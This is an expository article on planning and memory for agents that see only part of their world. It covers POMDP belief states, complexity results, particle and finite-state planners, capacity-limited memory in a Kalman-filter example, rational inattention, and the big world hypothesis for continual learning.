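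Kaelbling and colleagues point out that every action in a POMDP generally both changes the world and reveals something about it, so there is no separate class of actions for gathering information. A robot that stops to ask for directions gets information but arrives later, and one that crashes into a wall learns that it was in a dead end. The best policy accounts for both effects, so an agent that follows it explores exactly as much as is worthwhile, without needing a separately programmed drive to explore.

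### Reacting without remembering

An agent with no memory, which gives a fixed response to each observation, would be much simpler but does badly in the tiger game. It knows only the latest growl, so its expected loss from opening a door is always at least 6.5 points. Its best policy is therefore to listen forever and lose 1 point per step.

The damage can be arbitrarily large. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan proved this in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, using a problem with only two states, which look the same to the agent. In a warehouse version of the problem, a robot shuttles between two identical-looking docks. It earns a point for driving east from the west dock or west from the east dock. If it drives the wrong way, it hits a wall, loses a point and stays where it was.

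A robot without memory must respond to both docks in the same way. If it always drives east, it earns a point at most once, then hits the wall and loses a point on every later step. With a discount factor of 0.9, its total is −8 at best. Tossing a coin at each step does better, averaging zero. But a robot that alternates between east and west loses at most one point, on the first step, and then earns one on every later step, for a total of at least 8. It only has to remember which way it drove last. If every reward and penalty is a thousand times larger, so are the gaps between these policies.

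As Singh and colleagues observe, this example shows that methods designed for fully visible worlds can do much worse when even a little of the state is hidden, since the agent here confuses only two states. It also shows why randomness can help an agent that lacks memory. In a fully visible world, an agent can always act optimally with a fixed response to each state, but one that can't distinguish two places may do better by choosing its action at random in both.

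### The price of an exact answer

With two states, a belief is a number between 0 and 1, and with three it is a point in a triangle. For the warehouse with a thousand shelf places, it is a list of about $10^{301}$ probabilities, one for each arrangement of stock. Even in the tiger game the possible beliefs form a continuum, so a planner can't list the best action for each.

It can list plans instead. A plan is a tree that starts with an action and branches to a further action for each possible observation. In the tiger game, with three actions and two possible growls, there are 3 one-step plans, 27 two-step plans, 2,187 three-step plans, over 14 million four-step plans and roughly $10^{488}$ ten-step plans.

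Most of these plans are useless. A fixed plan's expected value is the average of its values in the different states, weighted by belief, so each plan is a straight line on a graph of value against belief. The highest line at each belief gives the best achievable value, so the planner can delete any plan whose line is never the highest. Of the 27 two-step plans for the tiger game, only five remain. To plan three steps ahead, the planner combines these five in every possible way and again deletes the useless plans. Kaelbling and colleagues improved on this with a method that searches for the useful plans directly, but even that became impractical beyond about 15 states and 15 observations, and a warehouse with four shelf places has 16 states.

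A cleverer algorithm is unlikely to solve the problem in general. In 1987, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that planning a finite number of steps ahead under partial observability is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long the computation takes. A complete problem is as hard as any in the class, so a fast method for POMDPs would give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE, including all of NP. Hardly anyone expects such a method to exist.

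Planning takes only polynomial time if the agent can see the whole state. If it can see nothing, planning is NP-complete, which is hard but probably easier than planning with partial sight. Although a blind agent is worse off than one with partial sight, its plan is simpler because it is a single list of actions, whereas an agent with partial sight needs a response to every series of observations it might receive.

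Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that, even after unlimited advance computation, an agent most likely can't carry out an optimal policy efficiently, step by step.

Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003), in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, proved that when an agent acts for ever, no algorithm can determine, for every POMDP, whether some policy achieves more than a given total reward. This holds with or without discounting, but discounting makes it much less serious. Suppose that no reward is larger than 10 points and the discount factor is 0.95. Everything after step 200 then adds less than a hundredth of a point, so a 200-step plan answers the question unless the target is within that distance of the best 200-step total. Without discounting, their result extends even to approximate answers.

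Approximation is hard in the finite case too. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* examines whether fast algorithms can guarantee a policy whose value is within a fixed factor or a fixed amount of the best. For several versions of the problem, such algorithms either cannot exist or could exist only if complexity classes collapsed, which is unlikely. According to the paper, designers must choose between such guarantees and efficient computation.

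These theorems are about the worst case. Many problems are far easier, and practical planners rely on this. The tiger game, for example, has a continuum of possible beliefs, but an agent can solve it by keeping a count and stopping at two.

### Planning for a sample of beliefs

Point-based planners compute plans for a sample of beliefs instead of all of them. They simulate the agent, collect some of the beliefs it reaches, and keep one good plan for each. When the real agent has a belief that isn't in the sample, it scores the stored plans against that belief and uses the best.

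An agent that starts the tiger game with a belief of 0.5 and plays well only ever has five different beliefs, so its planner needs to sample only those five. Kaelbling and colleagues took a similar approach early on to a hallway problem with 89 states, far too many for their exact method. They concentrated on the beliefs that came up often in simulation and found a very good solution. Such planners can fail when the agent reaches a belief unlike any in the sample, because none of its stored plans may be suitable.

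### Planning with guesses

Particle-based tree search represents the belief as a collection of specific guesses about the state, called particles, instead of writing it out explicitly. A state with a probability of 30% accounts for roughly 30% of the particles. To choose an action, the planner picks a particle, assumes it is true, and simulates a series of actions and observations from there. It repeats this many times from different particles to build a tree of plans, simulating actions more often if they did well in earlier simulations. Then it takes the action that looks best, receives a real observation, and replaces particles that fit the observation badly with copies of those that fit it well.

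*Vectorized Online POMDP Planning* (Hoerger, Sudrajat and Kurniawati, 2025) applies this approach on a laptop with a graphics chip. Its planner, VOPP, runs tens of thousands of simulations at once. In one test, a robot crosses a map of 169 cells without knowing which of two gates is open or where many of the obstacles are. The problem has $169 \times 2^{124}$ states, or about $4 \times 10^{39}$. VOPP reached the goal in 94% of trials, compared with 77% for an earlier parallel planner and 21% for POMCP, an older planner that runs one simulation at a time. VOPP scored 8.8 points on average with a hundredth of a second to plan each move, and 11.9 with a full second.

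This problem is easier than its number of states suggests, because most of the $2^{124}$ arrangements differ only in cells that the robot never goes near, and a planner that samples states doesn't have to treat them separately. A large number of actions is a more direct obstacle, because the planner has to find a good one among them. In another test, two robots collect rocks, some of them worthless, and have 3,025 joint actions to choose from at every step. With a second of planning per step, they collected 84% of the good rocks and 5% of the bad ones. The rival programs crashed on a problem of this size, so there are no other results to compare these with.

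A third test returns to the value of information. A robot has to cross a conference hall among 300 people, each of whom is either shy or curious. Shy people step out of its way and curious ones gather round it, but the robot can tell them apart only by how they move. It can also yell, which makes people back off but loses it points. Without being told which kind of crowd to expect, the robot got across in every trial. It averaged 77 steps and between two and three yells when everyone was shy, and 124 steps and twelve yells when everyone was curious.

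Graphics chips lose much of their advantage when simulated runs take different branches, because the chip has to process the branches one after another. *Vec-QMDP* (2026) makes this point and presents a planner for self-driving cars that runs on ordinary processors.

Particle planners give up any assurance about possibilities they haven't sampled. If the tiger is behind the left door in one world out of a million and the planner keeps ten thousand particles, it will probably plan as if that world did not exist. It also searches only a limited number of steps ahead and has to repeat the search before every action.

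### Planning with a handful of memory states

A finite-state controller goes further and drops the belief altogether, so it never computes a probability. It has a fixed number of memory states, each of which specifies an action, and each new observation determines the next state. The best policy for the tiger game needs only five states: no lead, a lead of one on either side, and a lead of two on either side.

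The number of memory states an agent needs depends on how accurate its senses are. If the growls come from the correct side only 65% of the time, the agent must wait until it has heard five more growls from one side than from the other, which makes it about 96% sure, and its controller has to be much larger. Kaelbling and colleagues note that the size of a problem alone gives no known limit on the size of its best controller. Some problems have no optimal finite controller, because the agent would have to count without limit.

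Small controllers still often perform well. Kutay, Eryilmaz and Shroff (2026), in *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs*, compared controllers with 4 to 16 memory states (2 to 4 bits) against a planner that tracked the full belief on eleven standard problems. Their own design equalled the full-belief planner on five problems and came within 1% on three more. It did worse on the other three, especially one where observations reveal little about the agent's location, on which it scored 0.60 against the planner's 2.08.

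They also proved that some losses are unavoidable. In one example, an agent has to say where an object is on a ring of 16 positions. Sometimes it sees the position itself and sometimes only how far the object has just moved. With 16 memory states it can always keep track. With 8, even the best possible controller is wrong half the time whenever it sees only the movement. (As Wen, Precup and colleagues (2025), in *Capacity-Constrained Continual Learning*, point out, finite-state controllers are a special case of agents with limited capacity.)

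Finding a good controller is hard. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* places the search for the best small policy over a finite number of steps in a class between NP and PSPACE, so restricting the policy's size makes planning easier, but it remains hard. If the controller has a fixed number of memory states and doesn't randomise, the problem is NP-complete, according to *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (2025). For controllers that do randomise, the usual methods find only local optima, policies that no small change would improve, according to *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026). Performance also depends heavily on the number of memory states, and no algorithm can determine in general how many are enough.

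A finite-state controller is small and fixed, so an engineer can check it before using it. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a neural network, which can handle state spaces too large for earlier model-based methods. It then extracts a finite-state controller that imitates the network and verifies how well the controller performs. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026) combines sampling with formal verification to produce controllers that provably meet a safety requirement, but leaves problems with large sets of observations to future work.

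### What the agent has to know already

All these methods assume that the agent knows the rules of its environment. Kaelbling and colleagues define their task as planning with "a complete and correct model of the world dynamics", and leave it to others to say where the model comes from. VOPP doesn't need tables of probabilities, but it does need a simulator that produces realistic states, observations and rewards. *VOiLA* (2026) uses learned models instead of a hand-written simulator, so its plans depend on what those models have learned. Robust controllers can handle a set of possible models, provided the designer has specified the set.

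The tiger game shows how much an agent can lose by acting on a wrong model. Suppose the agent believes that its hearing is 85% reliable when the true figure is 65%. It opens a door once it has heard the tiger on one side two more times than on the other. At that point it is 97% sure where the tiger is and expects to gain 6.7 points. But it is right only 78% of the time and loses nearly 15 points on average, even though it applies Bayes' rule correctly.

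The theory also assumes that the agent can store the model and update its belief exactly. The controller across town can do this only because we assume it has unlimited memory. A real computer would have to replace the $10^{301}$ probabilities with a much shorter summary, and the proof that the agent needs only its belief doesn't cover that summary.

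## What should an agent keep when its memory is limited?

An agent that stores only a short summary of its history can still act correctly if the summary distinguishes between histories that call for different responses. *Dude, Where's My State?* (2026), a study of memory in AI agents, groups possible histories into classes. Two histories belong to the same class if the same responses are right after both, whatever happens next. The agent needs a different state for each class. If two histories from different classes left it in the same state, it would respond to both in the same way, and at least one of those responses would be wrong. Keeping written notes doesn't remove this requirement, because any file the agent can read back counts as part of its state.

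The robot that shuttles between two identical docks has two classes of history, so one bit of memory is enough. The tiger game has five classes, so it needs three bits. When the memory is too small to separate all the classes, the agent will make mistakes, and it should keep whatever prevents the worst ones. Deciding what to keep requires a measure of how much information a memory holds about the past.

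### Measuring what a memory holds

Mutual information is the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another, on average. Suppose a box is equally likely to be on any of eight shelves. Finding it takes three yes-or-no questions, so the uncertainty, or entropy, is three bits. A note that names the right pair of shelves leaves one question to ask, so the note carries two bits of information about the box. In symbols,

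$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

where $H(X)$ is the entropy of $X$ before anyone learns $Y$, and $H(X \mid Y)$ is the average entropy afterwards.

An unreliable clue carries a fraction of a bit. In the tiger game, the tiger's position has one bit of entropy. A growl that comes from the correct side 85% of the time carries 0.39 bits about the position, and one that is right 65% of the time carries 0.07. For a quantity that follows a bell curve, each bit halves the curve's width and so divides the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) by four.

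Wen and colleagues use this measure to define a capacity constraint. If $S_t$ is the agent state and $H_t$ is the history of observations, the agent must satisfy

$$I(S_t; H_t) \le B$$

where $B$ is its capacity. The agent may choose freely what to store, as long as its state carries no more than $B$ about the history.

How much a limited memory helps depends on what it holds. In *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023) consider an agent that predicts its next observation. They measure its error in bits, relative to the forecast of an agent that remembers everything, and prove that memory reduces this error by exactly the number of bits of information it holds about the next observation. A one-bit memory therefore removes at most one bit of error, and a memory full of facts irrelevant to the next observation removes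 none.

### Tracking a drifting temperature

Wen and colleagues solved the problem of what to keep in a case where every quantity has a formula. Suppose the warehouse has a cold store whose temperature drifts around its normal level. Let $\theta_t$ be the number of degrees above or below normal at hour $t$, and $Y_t$ the reading of a faulty thermometer. They change according to

$$\theta_{t+1} = A\theta_t + \omega_t, \qquad Y_t = C\theta_t + \nu_t$$

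With $A = 0.95$, the temperature keeps 95% of its deviation from one hour to the next, and a random disturbance $\omega_t$ then pushes it up or down. The thermometer has sensitivity $C = 1$ and random error $\nu_t$. Both $\omega_t$ and $\nu_t$ have variance 1. The agent's loss is its average squared error in estimating the current temperature.

If memory is unlimited, the best method is the Kalman filter, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. It predicts the new temperature from the old estimate, then moves that prediction part of the way towards the new reading. In this example, the fraction settles at 61%. If the old estimate was 2 degrees above normal, the filter predicts 1.9. If the thermometer then reads 4.9, the new estimate is 1.9 + 0.61 × 3, or about 3.7. As with a belief state, the agent can then discard the reading.

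Storing that estimate exactly would still take unlimited capacity. As the economist Sims (2006), in *Rational Inattention*, points out, an arbitrary real number has infinitely many digits and can carry infinite information. An agent with limited capacity has to blur the number. Wen and colleagues proved that the best blurred version is

$$\hat\theta_t = (1 - e^{-2B})\,\bar\theta_t + \epsilon_t$$

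where $\bar\theta_t$ is the Kalman estimate and $\epsilon_t$ is random noise that the agent adds itself. Here $B$ is in nats, a unit based on natural logarithms; one bit is about 0.69 nats. With one bit, $e^{-2B}$ is a quarter, so the agent keeps three quarters of the estimate. In place of 3.7 degrees it stores about 2.8, plus noise that is typically a little over a degree in either direction.

The noise acts roughly like rounding, making the later digits meaningless. Because a noisy record is less reliable, the agent should also shrink it towards its prior guess, the normal temperature. A one-bit agent that added noise without shrinking would need noise of variance 3.22 to stay within its capacity, and its memory would add the same amount to its loss. With shrinking, it would add only 2.41.

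The total loss in the long run is

$$M + e^{-2B}(\Sigma - M)$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the variance of the temperature itself, about 10.26, which is the loss of an agent that always guesses "normal". $M$ is the loss of the Kalman filter, about 0.61. This loss comes from partial observation, because the thermometer is faulty, and more memory can't reduce it. Any loss above $M$ comes from limited memory.

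| Capacity | Loss from partial observation | Loss from limited memory | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 9.65 | 10.26 |
| 1 bit | 0.61 | 2.41 | 3.02 |
| 2 bits | 0.61 | 0.60 | 1.21 |
| 3 bits | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| Unlimited | 0.61 | 0 | 0.61 |

Each added bit of memory removes three quarters of the remaining loss from limited memory, so the first bits reduce the loss far more than later ones. At two bits, limited memory and the imperfect thermometer contribute almost equally to the loss. A perfect thermometer would bring it to 0.64, and unlimited memory would bring it to 0.61. At three bits, the thermometer causes more of the loss than limited memory does.

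The agent must also update its blurred record every hour without going back to the original readings. Wen and colleagues proved that the errors don't accumulate when the agent tracks a single quantity. In the cold store, only about 14% of the old noise's variance remains after each update, and the agent has to add fresh noise to stay within its capacity. It does as well as an agent that could consult every past reading before storing its estimate. For several interacting quantities, Wen and colleagues proved the same only under certain conditions and left open whether those conditions are necessary.

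### Dividing memory among many quantities

An agent usually has more than one thing to keep track of. If the quantities don't interact, its memory loss is the sum

$$\sum_i e^{-2B_i}\lambda_i \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_i B_i = B$$

where $B_i$ is the capacity it gives to quantity $i$. The number $\lambda_i$, which equals $\Sigma_i - M_i$, is the quantity's explainable variance, meaning the part of its fluctuation that a perfect memory of the readings would account for.

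If two quantities have explainable variances of 16 and 1, the first bit of memory can reduce the 16 to 4 or the 1 to 0.25, so it should go to the larger. The second bit should go there too, because reducing the 4 to 1 lowers the loss by 3, while reducing the other quantity's 1 to 0.25 lowers it by only 0.75. The memory loss is then 1 on each quantity, or 2 in total, compared with 4.25 if each had received one bit. The two quantities are now equally worth remembering, so the agent should split any further capacity equally between them.

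The same rule works for any number of quantities. The agent reduces the memory loss for each quantity that starts above a common level down to that level, and gives no memory to quantities that start below it. As capacity grows, the level falls and more quantities receive memory. An agent with little memory should therefore store nothing about some quantities, even if its sensors measure them every hour.

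Wen and colleagues applied the rule to 300 quantities in three groups of a hundred. In one case the groups differ in how slowly they drift, in another in the size of the disturbances, and in another in the quality of the sensors. Solving the equations gives the total capacity at which each group first receives any memory:

| Difference between the groups | Explainable variance of each quantity | Second group starts at | Third group starts at |
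|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the deviation kept at each step: 0.99, 0.95, 0.9 | 49.6, 9.6, 4.7 | 118 bits | 223 bits |
| Variance of the disturbances: 10, 3, 1 | 101.6, 30.0, 9.6 | 88 bits | 252 bits |
| Sensors: accurate, noisy, noisy and insensitive | 10.2, 7.8, 3.3 | 19 bits | 145 bits |

In the slow-drift case, the agent should give the slowest group more than one bit per quantity before it remembers anything about the others. In the sensor case, all 300 quantities fluctuate equally, and those with the worst sensors get memory last. This is perhaps less intuitive, because the agent is most uncertain about those quantities, but their readings contain little worth keeping.

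In another case, an agent divides its memory among a hundred pairs of quantities, in which one member influences the other, and a hundred single quantities that are otherwise similar. The best division gives each pair more than twice the capacity of a single quantity, and the pair's advantage grows as memory becomes scarcer. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because the members of a pair share information. At the smallest capacities, the conditions for their result don't hold, and the best division is unknown.

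These calculations assume that equal squared errors are equally harmful for every quantity. If errors about some quantities are more harmful, the agent can multiply each quantity's explainable variance by its importance and apply the same rule. A quantity with an explainable variance of 1 then gets as much memory as one with an explainable variance of 16 if errors about the first are 16 times as harmful.

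### Rational inattention

Economists reached similar mathematics while trying to explain why prices and spending respond slowly and somewhat erratically to news, even when the news is freely available. In *Implications of rational inattention*, Sims (2003) proposed that people's actions can depend on what they observe only through a channel that carries a limited amount of information at a time, and that people can choose what to send through it. For example, a shopkeeper could look up every supplier's price each morning but checks only a few.

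In Sims's main problem, an agent tracks a moving target, such as the most profitable price. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2018) describe in *Dynamic Rational Inattention* how the best policy reproduces the puzzling behaviour, in which the agent responds late to changes in the target and its actions contain noise. They also find that when the target has more complicated dynamics, the agent should attend to a mixture of the best current action and whatever best predicts the best future actions, so it begins to respond to some changes before they matter.

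The limit in this problem is on how much information comes in during each period, and the agent remembers all of it. Wen and colleagues' agent sees its readings for free and has a limit on what it retains. The difference is large. Suppose that the cold store has a perfect thermometer. For a target that moves like this temperature, the lowest possible loss in Sims's problem is

$$\frac{1}{2^{2\kappa} - 0.95^2}$$

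where $\kappa$ is the number of bits that come in each hour. With one bit an hour, the loss is 0.32. With one bit of memory and no limit on inflow, it is 2.56. The agent with perfect memory adds each hour's bit to what it already knows, so it always has about two and a half bits of information about the current temperature.

Other versions charge the agent for information instead of setting a fixed limit. *Rational Inattention*, a review by Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), gives the example of a manager who sets a price under uncertain market conditions. The manager's response is again a scaled-down version of the ideal response, plus noise. If the variance of the conditions is below a threshold, the manager ignores them. If it is four times the threshold, the manager acquires one bit of information and responds three quarters as strongly as a fully informed manager would. Higher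 stakes lower the threshold, and a higher charge for information raises it.

The recipe of shrinking and adding noise depends on uncertainty that follows a bell curve and a penalty equal to the squared error. Matějka and Sims (2011), in *Discrete Actions in Information-Constrained Tracking Problems*, showed that in a broad class of other problems the agent does best by choosing from a discrete set of actions, even though the problem is continuous. For example, a shop that could charge any price might alternate between a regular price and a sale price. The agent should then summarise the past as one of a few categories, as a finite-state controller does.

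Some evidence counts against the approach as a theory of human behaviour. If the cost of attention depends only on mutual information, telling 49 balls from 51 should be as easy as telling 10 from 90, because both tasks distinguish between two possibilities. People in experiments find the close comparison much harder. Maćkowiak and colleagues conclude that other cost functions may suit perception better, and that the theory best describes repeated decisions with plenty of available information. The objection is weaker for a designed agent that can encode its memory in any way.

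### Information about the future

Storing information about the past uses up an agent's limited memory, but that information can improve its actions only if it helps predict the future, because acting takes time. *Predictability, complexity and learning* (Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, 2001) defines "predictive information" as the mutual information between the past and the future. It proves that in a world whose statistics don't change over time, predictive information grows more slowly than the record of observations, so the share of the record that helps with prediction shrinks towards zero as the record gets longer.

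They distinguish worlds by how fast predictive information grows. In some it stays finite however long the agent watches. If the cold store has a perfect thermometer, for instance, the whole record carries only about 1.7 bits about all future temperatures, and the latest reading contains all of them. In other worlds there is a fixed rule to learn. If the rule has $K$ unknown numbers, predictive information after $N$ observations grows roughly as

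$$\frac{K}{2}\log_2 N$$

For a gate with one unknown probability of opening, quadrupling the number of trials adds one bit of predictive information. Predictive information can grow faster, as a power of the number of observations, when no finite list of numbers describes the rule, such as when the agent must learn the shape of an arbitrary smooth curve.

This suggests a general rule for memory. For a given amount of information stored about the past, an agent should keep the summary that carries the most information about the future. Bialek, de Ruyter van Steveninck and Tishby (2007) apply this rule to brains in *Efficient representation as a design principle for neural coding and computation*. Finding that summary is an example of the "information bottleneck" problem. For a signal that drifts like the cold store's temperature and is measured with noise, the rule selects the filter that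 best separates the signal from the noise, so it keeps the same information as the Kalman filter.

*Intuitive dissection of the Gaussian information bottleneck method* (Galstyan, Tjalma and ten Wolde, 2025) examines how best to summarise observations when all the variables follow bell curves. At low capacity, the best summary is a single noisy number, a weighted mixture of the observations. Further numbers are added one at a time as capacity passes successive thresholds. In one example, a weight bounces on a spring under random pushes. Its position and speed together determine everything predictable about its future, and the best way to encode them depends on how far ahead the agent has to forecast.

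There is some evidence that living things do this. *Predictive information in a sensory population* (2013) reports that, in tests with a simple artificial visual world, the retina represents predictive information efficiently and perhaps almost optimally. It is less certain that evolution should favour such efficiency. In 2007, Bialek and his co-authors only conjectured that an organism with the best trade-off between fitness and resources would also have the best trade-off between bits about the future and bits about the past. But a bit that predicts a predator is worth more than one that predicts the shape of a cloud. Wen and colleagues avoid this difficulty by minimising a specified loss directly.

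### What the capacity constraint leaves out

The constraint limits the average amount of information kept, whereas a real memory has a fixed size. An agent could satisfy a one-bit limit by keeping ten bits on one randomly chosen day in ten and nothing on the other days, but a one-bit chip can never carry more than one bit about the history. A real memory therefore cannot achieve a lower loss than Wen and colleagues' formula gives. In the cold store, a physical bit could record only something like "warmer than normal" or "colder than normal". Even if the agent could consult all past readings each time it set the bit, its loss would be about 4.1, compared with 3.02 in the formula. The gap narrows when a large memory holds many quantities, because the agent can encode them jointly.

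This theory sets no limit on computation. The agent can run the Kalman filter, work out the best encoding and decode its own memory, however many quantities are involved. The argument about classes of histories in *Dude, Where's My State?* also leaves computation unlimited, since it counts the states an agent needs but not the work of computing or using them.

The agent also only has to estimate the temperature. Its choices don't affect the temperature, so it never has to weigh a better memory against a better action. *Rationally inattentive control of Markov processes* (2015) extends the economists' approach to agents whose actions influence what they observe, with a limit on how much information each observation can carry about the current state. Wen and colleagues leave the corresponding problem for limited memory, including reinforcement learning, to future work.

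The most generous assumption is that the agent already knows the true model, as in POMDP planning. This knowledge doesn't count towards the agent's capacity, because the agent didn't learn it from its history. For 300 quantities that all influence one another, describing the drift alone takes a table of 90,000 numbers. An agent that had to learn those numbers would have to store what it learned in the same limited memory as its estimates, and start discarding readings before it knew which quantities drift slowly enough to be worth remembering.

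## Does an agent in a much larger world ever finish learning?

If what an agent has to learn about its world is short enough to fit in its memory, learning comes to an end. The robot with the unreliable gate, for example, only had to find out whether the gate was good or bad. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* compares a learner with an agent that knew the answer from the start, and calls the learner's shortfall regret. Let $\chi$ be the fixed fact or rule that the agent has to learn. If the agent has unlimited memory and predicts as well as its history allows, its average regret over $T$ steps is at most

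$$\frac{H(\chi)}{T}$$

The gate's quality has one bit of entropy, so the robot's expected prediction errors from not knowing it add up to at most one bit, even over a million trips. An agent whose memory is too small to hold $\chi$ has no such guarantee. It can keep incurring regret forever, and it may do best by never settling on an answer.

### The big world hypothesis

In a 2024 workshop paper, Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton defended the big world hypothesis, the claim that in many problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent. Such an agent has to rely on approximations, and more experience doesn't help if it has no capacity left to store what it would learn. According to a talk summary by Amii, an AI institute in Alberta, Javed said that the agent needs approximations "even in the limit of infinite data".

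Javed and Sutton argue that the problem will persist even as computers grow more powerful, because the world an agent faces grows too. Better sensors deliver more data, and other computers are part of the world. A trading program that moves to a faster machine has to predict rivals that have also moved to faster machines. The argument is strongest where an agent deals with other agents like itself. It is weaker for a fixed task, such as finding boxes in one warehouse, because a large enough computer may be able to learn everything the task requires.

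### Tracking in a world that never changes

Suppose the warehouse has eight aisles, and most orders come from one aisle in winter and another in summer. The two busy aisles were picked independently at random and stay the same every year. Each season lasts 180 days. The robot knows the date, parks each morning where it expects the day's orders, and learns by evening which aisle was busy. It has three bits of memory for this job, enough to store one aisle number.

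If the robot learns the winter aisle and then stops learning, it is right every day in winter and one day in eight in summer, or 56% of the time. If it overwrites its number every evening, it is usually wrong only on the first day of a season, and is right 99.5% of the time. Researchers call this continual readjustment of a partial solution to fit present circumstances tracking. The small robot must keep learning, even though the warehouse is unchanging, because it can't store both aisles. A robot with six bits could store both, and would have nothing left to learn after a year.

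The example is a variant of one in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, where a small neural network forecasts electricity prices that follow one of two seasonal patterns. The network has to relearn each pattern each time its season returns.

Tracking depends on the near future resembling the recent past, which Koop (2008), in *Investigating Experience*, calls temporal coherence. If the busy aisle alternated daily between the same two aisles, the tracking robot would always be using the previous day's number. It would be right only one day in eight, while the robot that stopped learning would still be right 56% of the time.

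Sutton, Koop and Silver (2007), in *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments*, argued for tracking with a problem called Black and White. An agent wanders at random over a block of black squares and a block of white squares, and sometimes has to predict the colour beneath it before looking. In Juneja's (2020) description, the agent learns a single number, which determines the probability it gives to each colour. The two colours are equally common, so the best fixed prediction is 50%. An agent with a high learning rate favours the colour it saw last. If successive looks show the same colour 95% of the time, guessing the last colour seen is right 95% of the time, compared with 50% for a fixed guess.

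Sutton and colleagues found the same advantage in computer Go. Even the 5-by-5 board they used has about $4 \times 10^{11}$ legal positions, and a program that converges must use one set of weights for all of them. The tracking program used the same representation but readjusted its weights for the current position by playing simulated games from it. It found correct moves that the converging program missed. The tracking program also used extra computation during the game, so the comparison isn't purely about memory.

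Their last result is that an algorithm that adjusts its own learning rate had a dramatic long-term effect on performance in Black and White, but only a small effect in a comparable problem where the agent converges. This makes sense because a converging agent with a poor learning rate still reaches a solution eventually, while a tracking agent with a poor learning rate performs a little worse at every step for as long as it runs.

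### Worlds that change only for small agents

People usually call a world non-stationary if its rules change. Kumar, Jeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, define the term relative to an agent. If $U_t$ is the agent state and $X_t$ the observation at time $t$, the world is non-stationary for that agent when

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty}\; I(X_{t+1};\, X_{t+2:\infty} \mid U_t) > 0$$

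The expression measures how much the next observation reveals about all later ones, beyond what the agent already knows. The condition requires that this amount does not tend to zero over time. For the six-bit robot, it is zero after the first year. For the tracking robot with three bits, the first day of every summer provides three bits of new information about future summers.

A world can be non-stationary for an agent without giving it a reason to keep learning. If the busy aisle alternates daily, a robot that has stored only one aisle number gets new information every second day, but it would have to erase an equally useful number to record it. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge such cases, in which the best policy converges because the whole history is equally informative about the future. They therefore add a separate requirement for a big world, that the best agent of any finite capacity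 must never stop absorbing new information.

They also prove that an agent's long-run prediction error, compared with an agent that remembers everything, is the average over time of two quantities:

$$\underbrace{I(X_{t+2:T};\, U_t \mid U_{t+1}, X_{t+1})}_{\text{forgetting}} \;+\; \underbrace{I(X_{t+1:T};\, X_t \mid U_t)}_{\text{implasticity}}$$

Forgetting is information about the future that the agent's previous state contained but that neither its new state nor its latest observation contains. Implasticity is information about the future that the agent failed to absorb from its latest observation.

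The tracking robot's error is all forgetting. It erases three useful bits at each change of season, which averages one sixtieth of a bit per day. The robot that stopped learning ignores three useful bits on every summer day, so its error is all implasticity and averages one and a half bits per day.

Both quantities concern only the future, so an agent can discard information that will never matter again without penalty. The usual tests for "catastrophic forgetting", by contrast, check whether a network can still do its old tasks, even if those tasks will never return.

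*Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* studies an agent that moves its estimate part of the way towards each new reading of a quantity that drifts like the cold store's temperature. Over most of the range of step sizes, larger steps increase forgetting and reduce implasticity. The best step size in this case doesn't depend on the agent's capacity, so a small memory is not always a reason to adapt faster. An agent with one bit of memory should give recent readings the same relative weight as an agent with unlimited memory.

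Another of its examples involves an agent that never learns a fixed fact about its world. Suppose a lamp changes colour between looks with a fixed probability, which is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.7. An agent with unlimited memory works out which probability is correct, and then predicts the colour correctly 90% or 70% of the time, an average of 80%. An agent with one bit of memory does best by remembering the last colour and predicting it again. It is right 90% or 30% of the time, an average of 60%, and remains 20 percentage points behind however long it watches.

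Kumar and colleagues define learning very broadly, so that an agent stops learning only when its state never changes again. By this definition, the one-bit lamp watcher never stops learning, even though it follows the same simple rule forever. A neural network with frozen weights also never stops learning if it keeps recent inputs in a working memory. The theory shows that a small agent may need to keep updating something, but it doesn't show that engineers must keep retraining a network's weights.

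### How fast error falls with capacity

If a little more memory would remove nearly all of the error, the agent's smallness wouldn't matter much. Kumar and colleagues call a world $k$-complex if the lowest error that an agent of capacity $c$ can achieve falls as

$$\mathcal{L}(c) = \Theta\!\left(\frac{1}{c^k}\right)$$

The symbol $\Theta$ means that the error stays between two fixed multiples of $1/c^k$. If $k$ is 1, ten times the capacity gives roughly a tenth of the error, however large the agent already is. If $k$ is one half, the agent needs a hundred times the capacity for the same improvement.

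The cold store is not a big world in this sense, because each added bit removed three quarters of the remaining loss from limited memory. Going from one bit to eight divides that loss by 16,384, whereas it would divide the error by only eight in a world where error is exactly proportional to $1/c$. Kumar and colleagues took the idea from large language models, whose error has fallen as a power of the computing used to train them, with no sudden levelling off.

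The test case is Rule 110, a row of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell's new value depends on its own old value and those of its two neighbours. An infinite row following this rule can run any computer program. In the experiment, a neural network saw 16 cells of a 32-cell ring and had to predict them up to 16 steps ahead. Influence spreads one cell per step, so the hidden cells at first affect only the edges of the visible half, but after eight steps they can affect all of it. For the longer forecasts, doubling the size of the network roughly halved the error, which matches $k = 1$.

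That pattern can't continue indefinitely on a ring of 32 cells, which has only about four billion states. Kumar and colleagues note that an agent with unlimited capacity could recover the hidden cells from its history. They wanted a test that needs little compute, and the ring provides one by imitating a big world for small networks.

### An agent that runs inside its world

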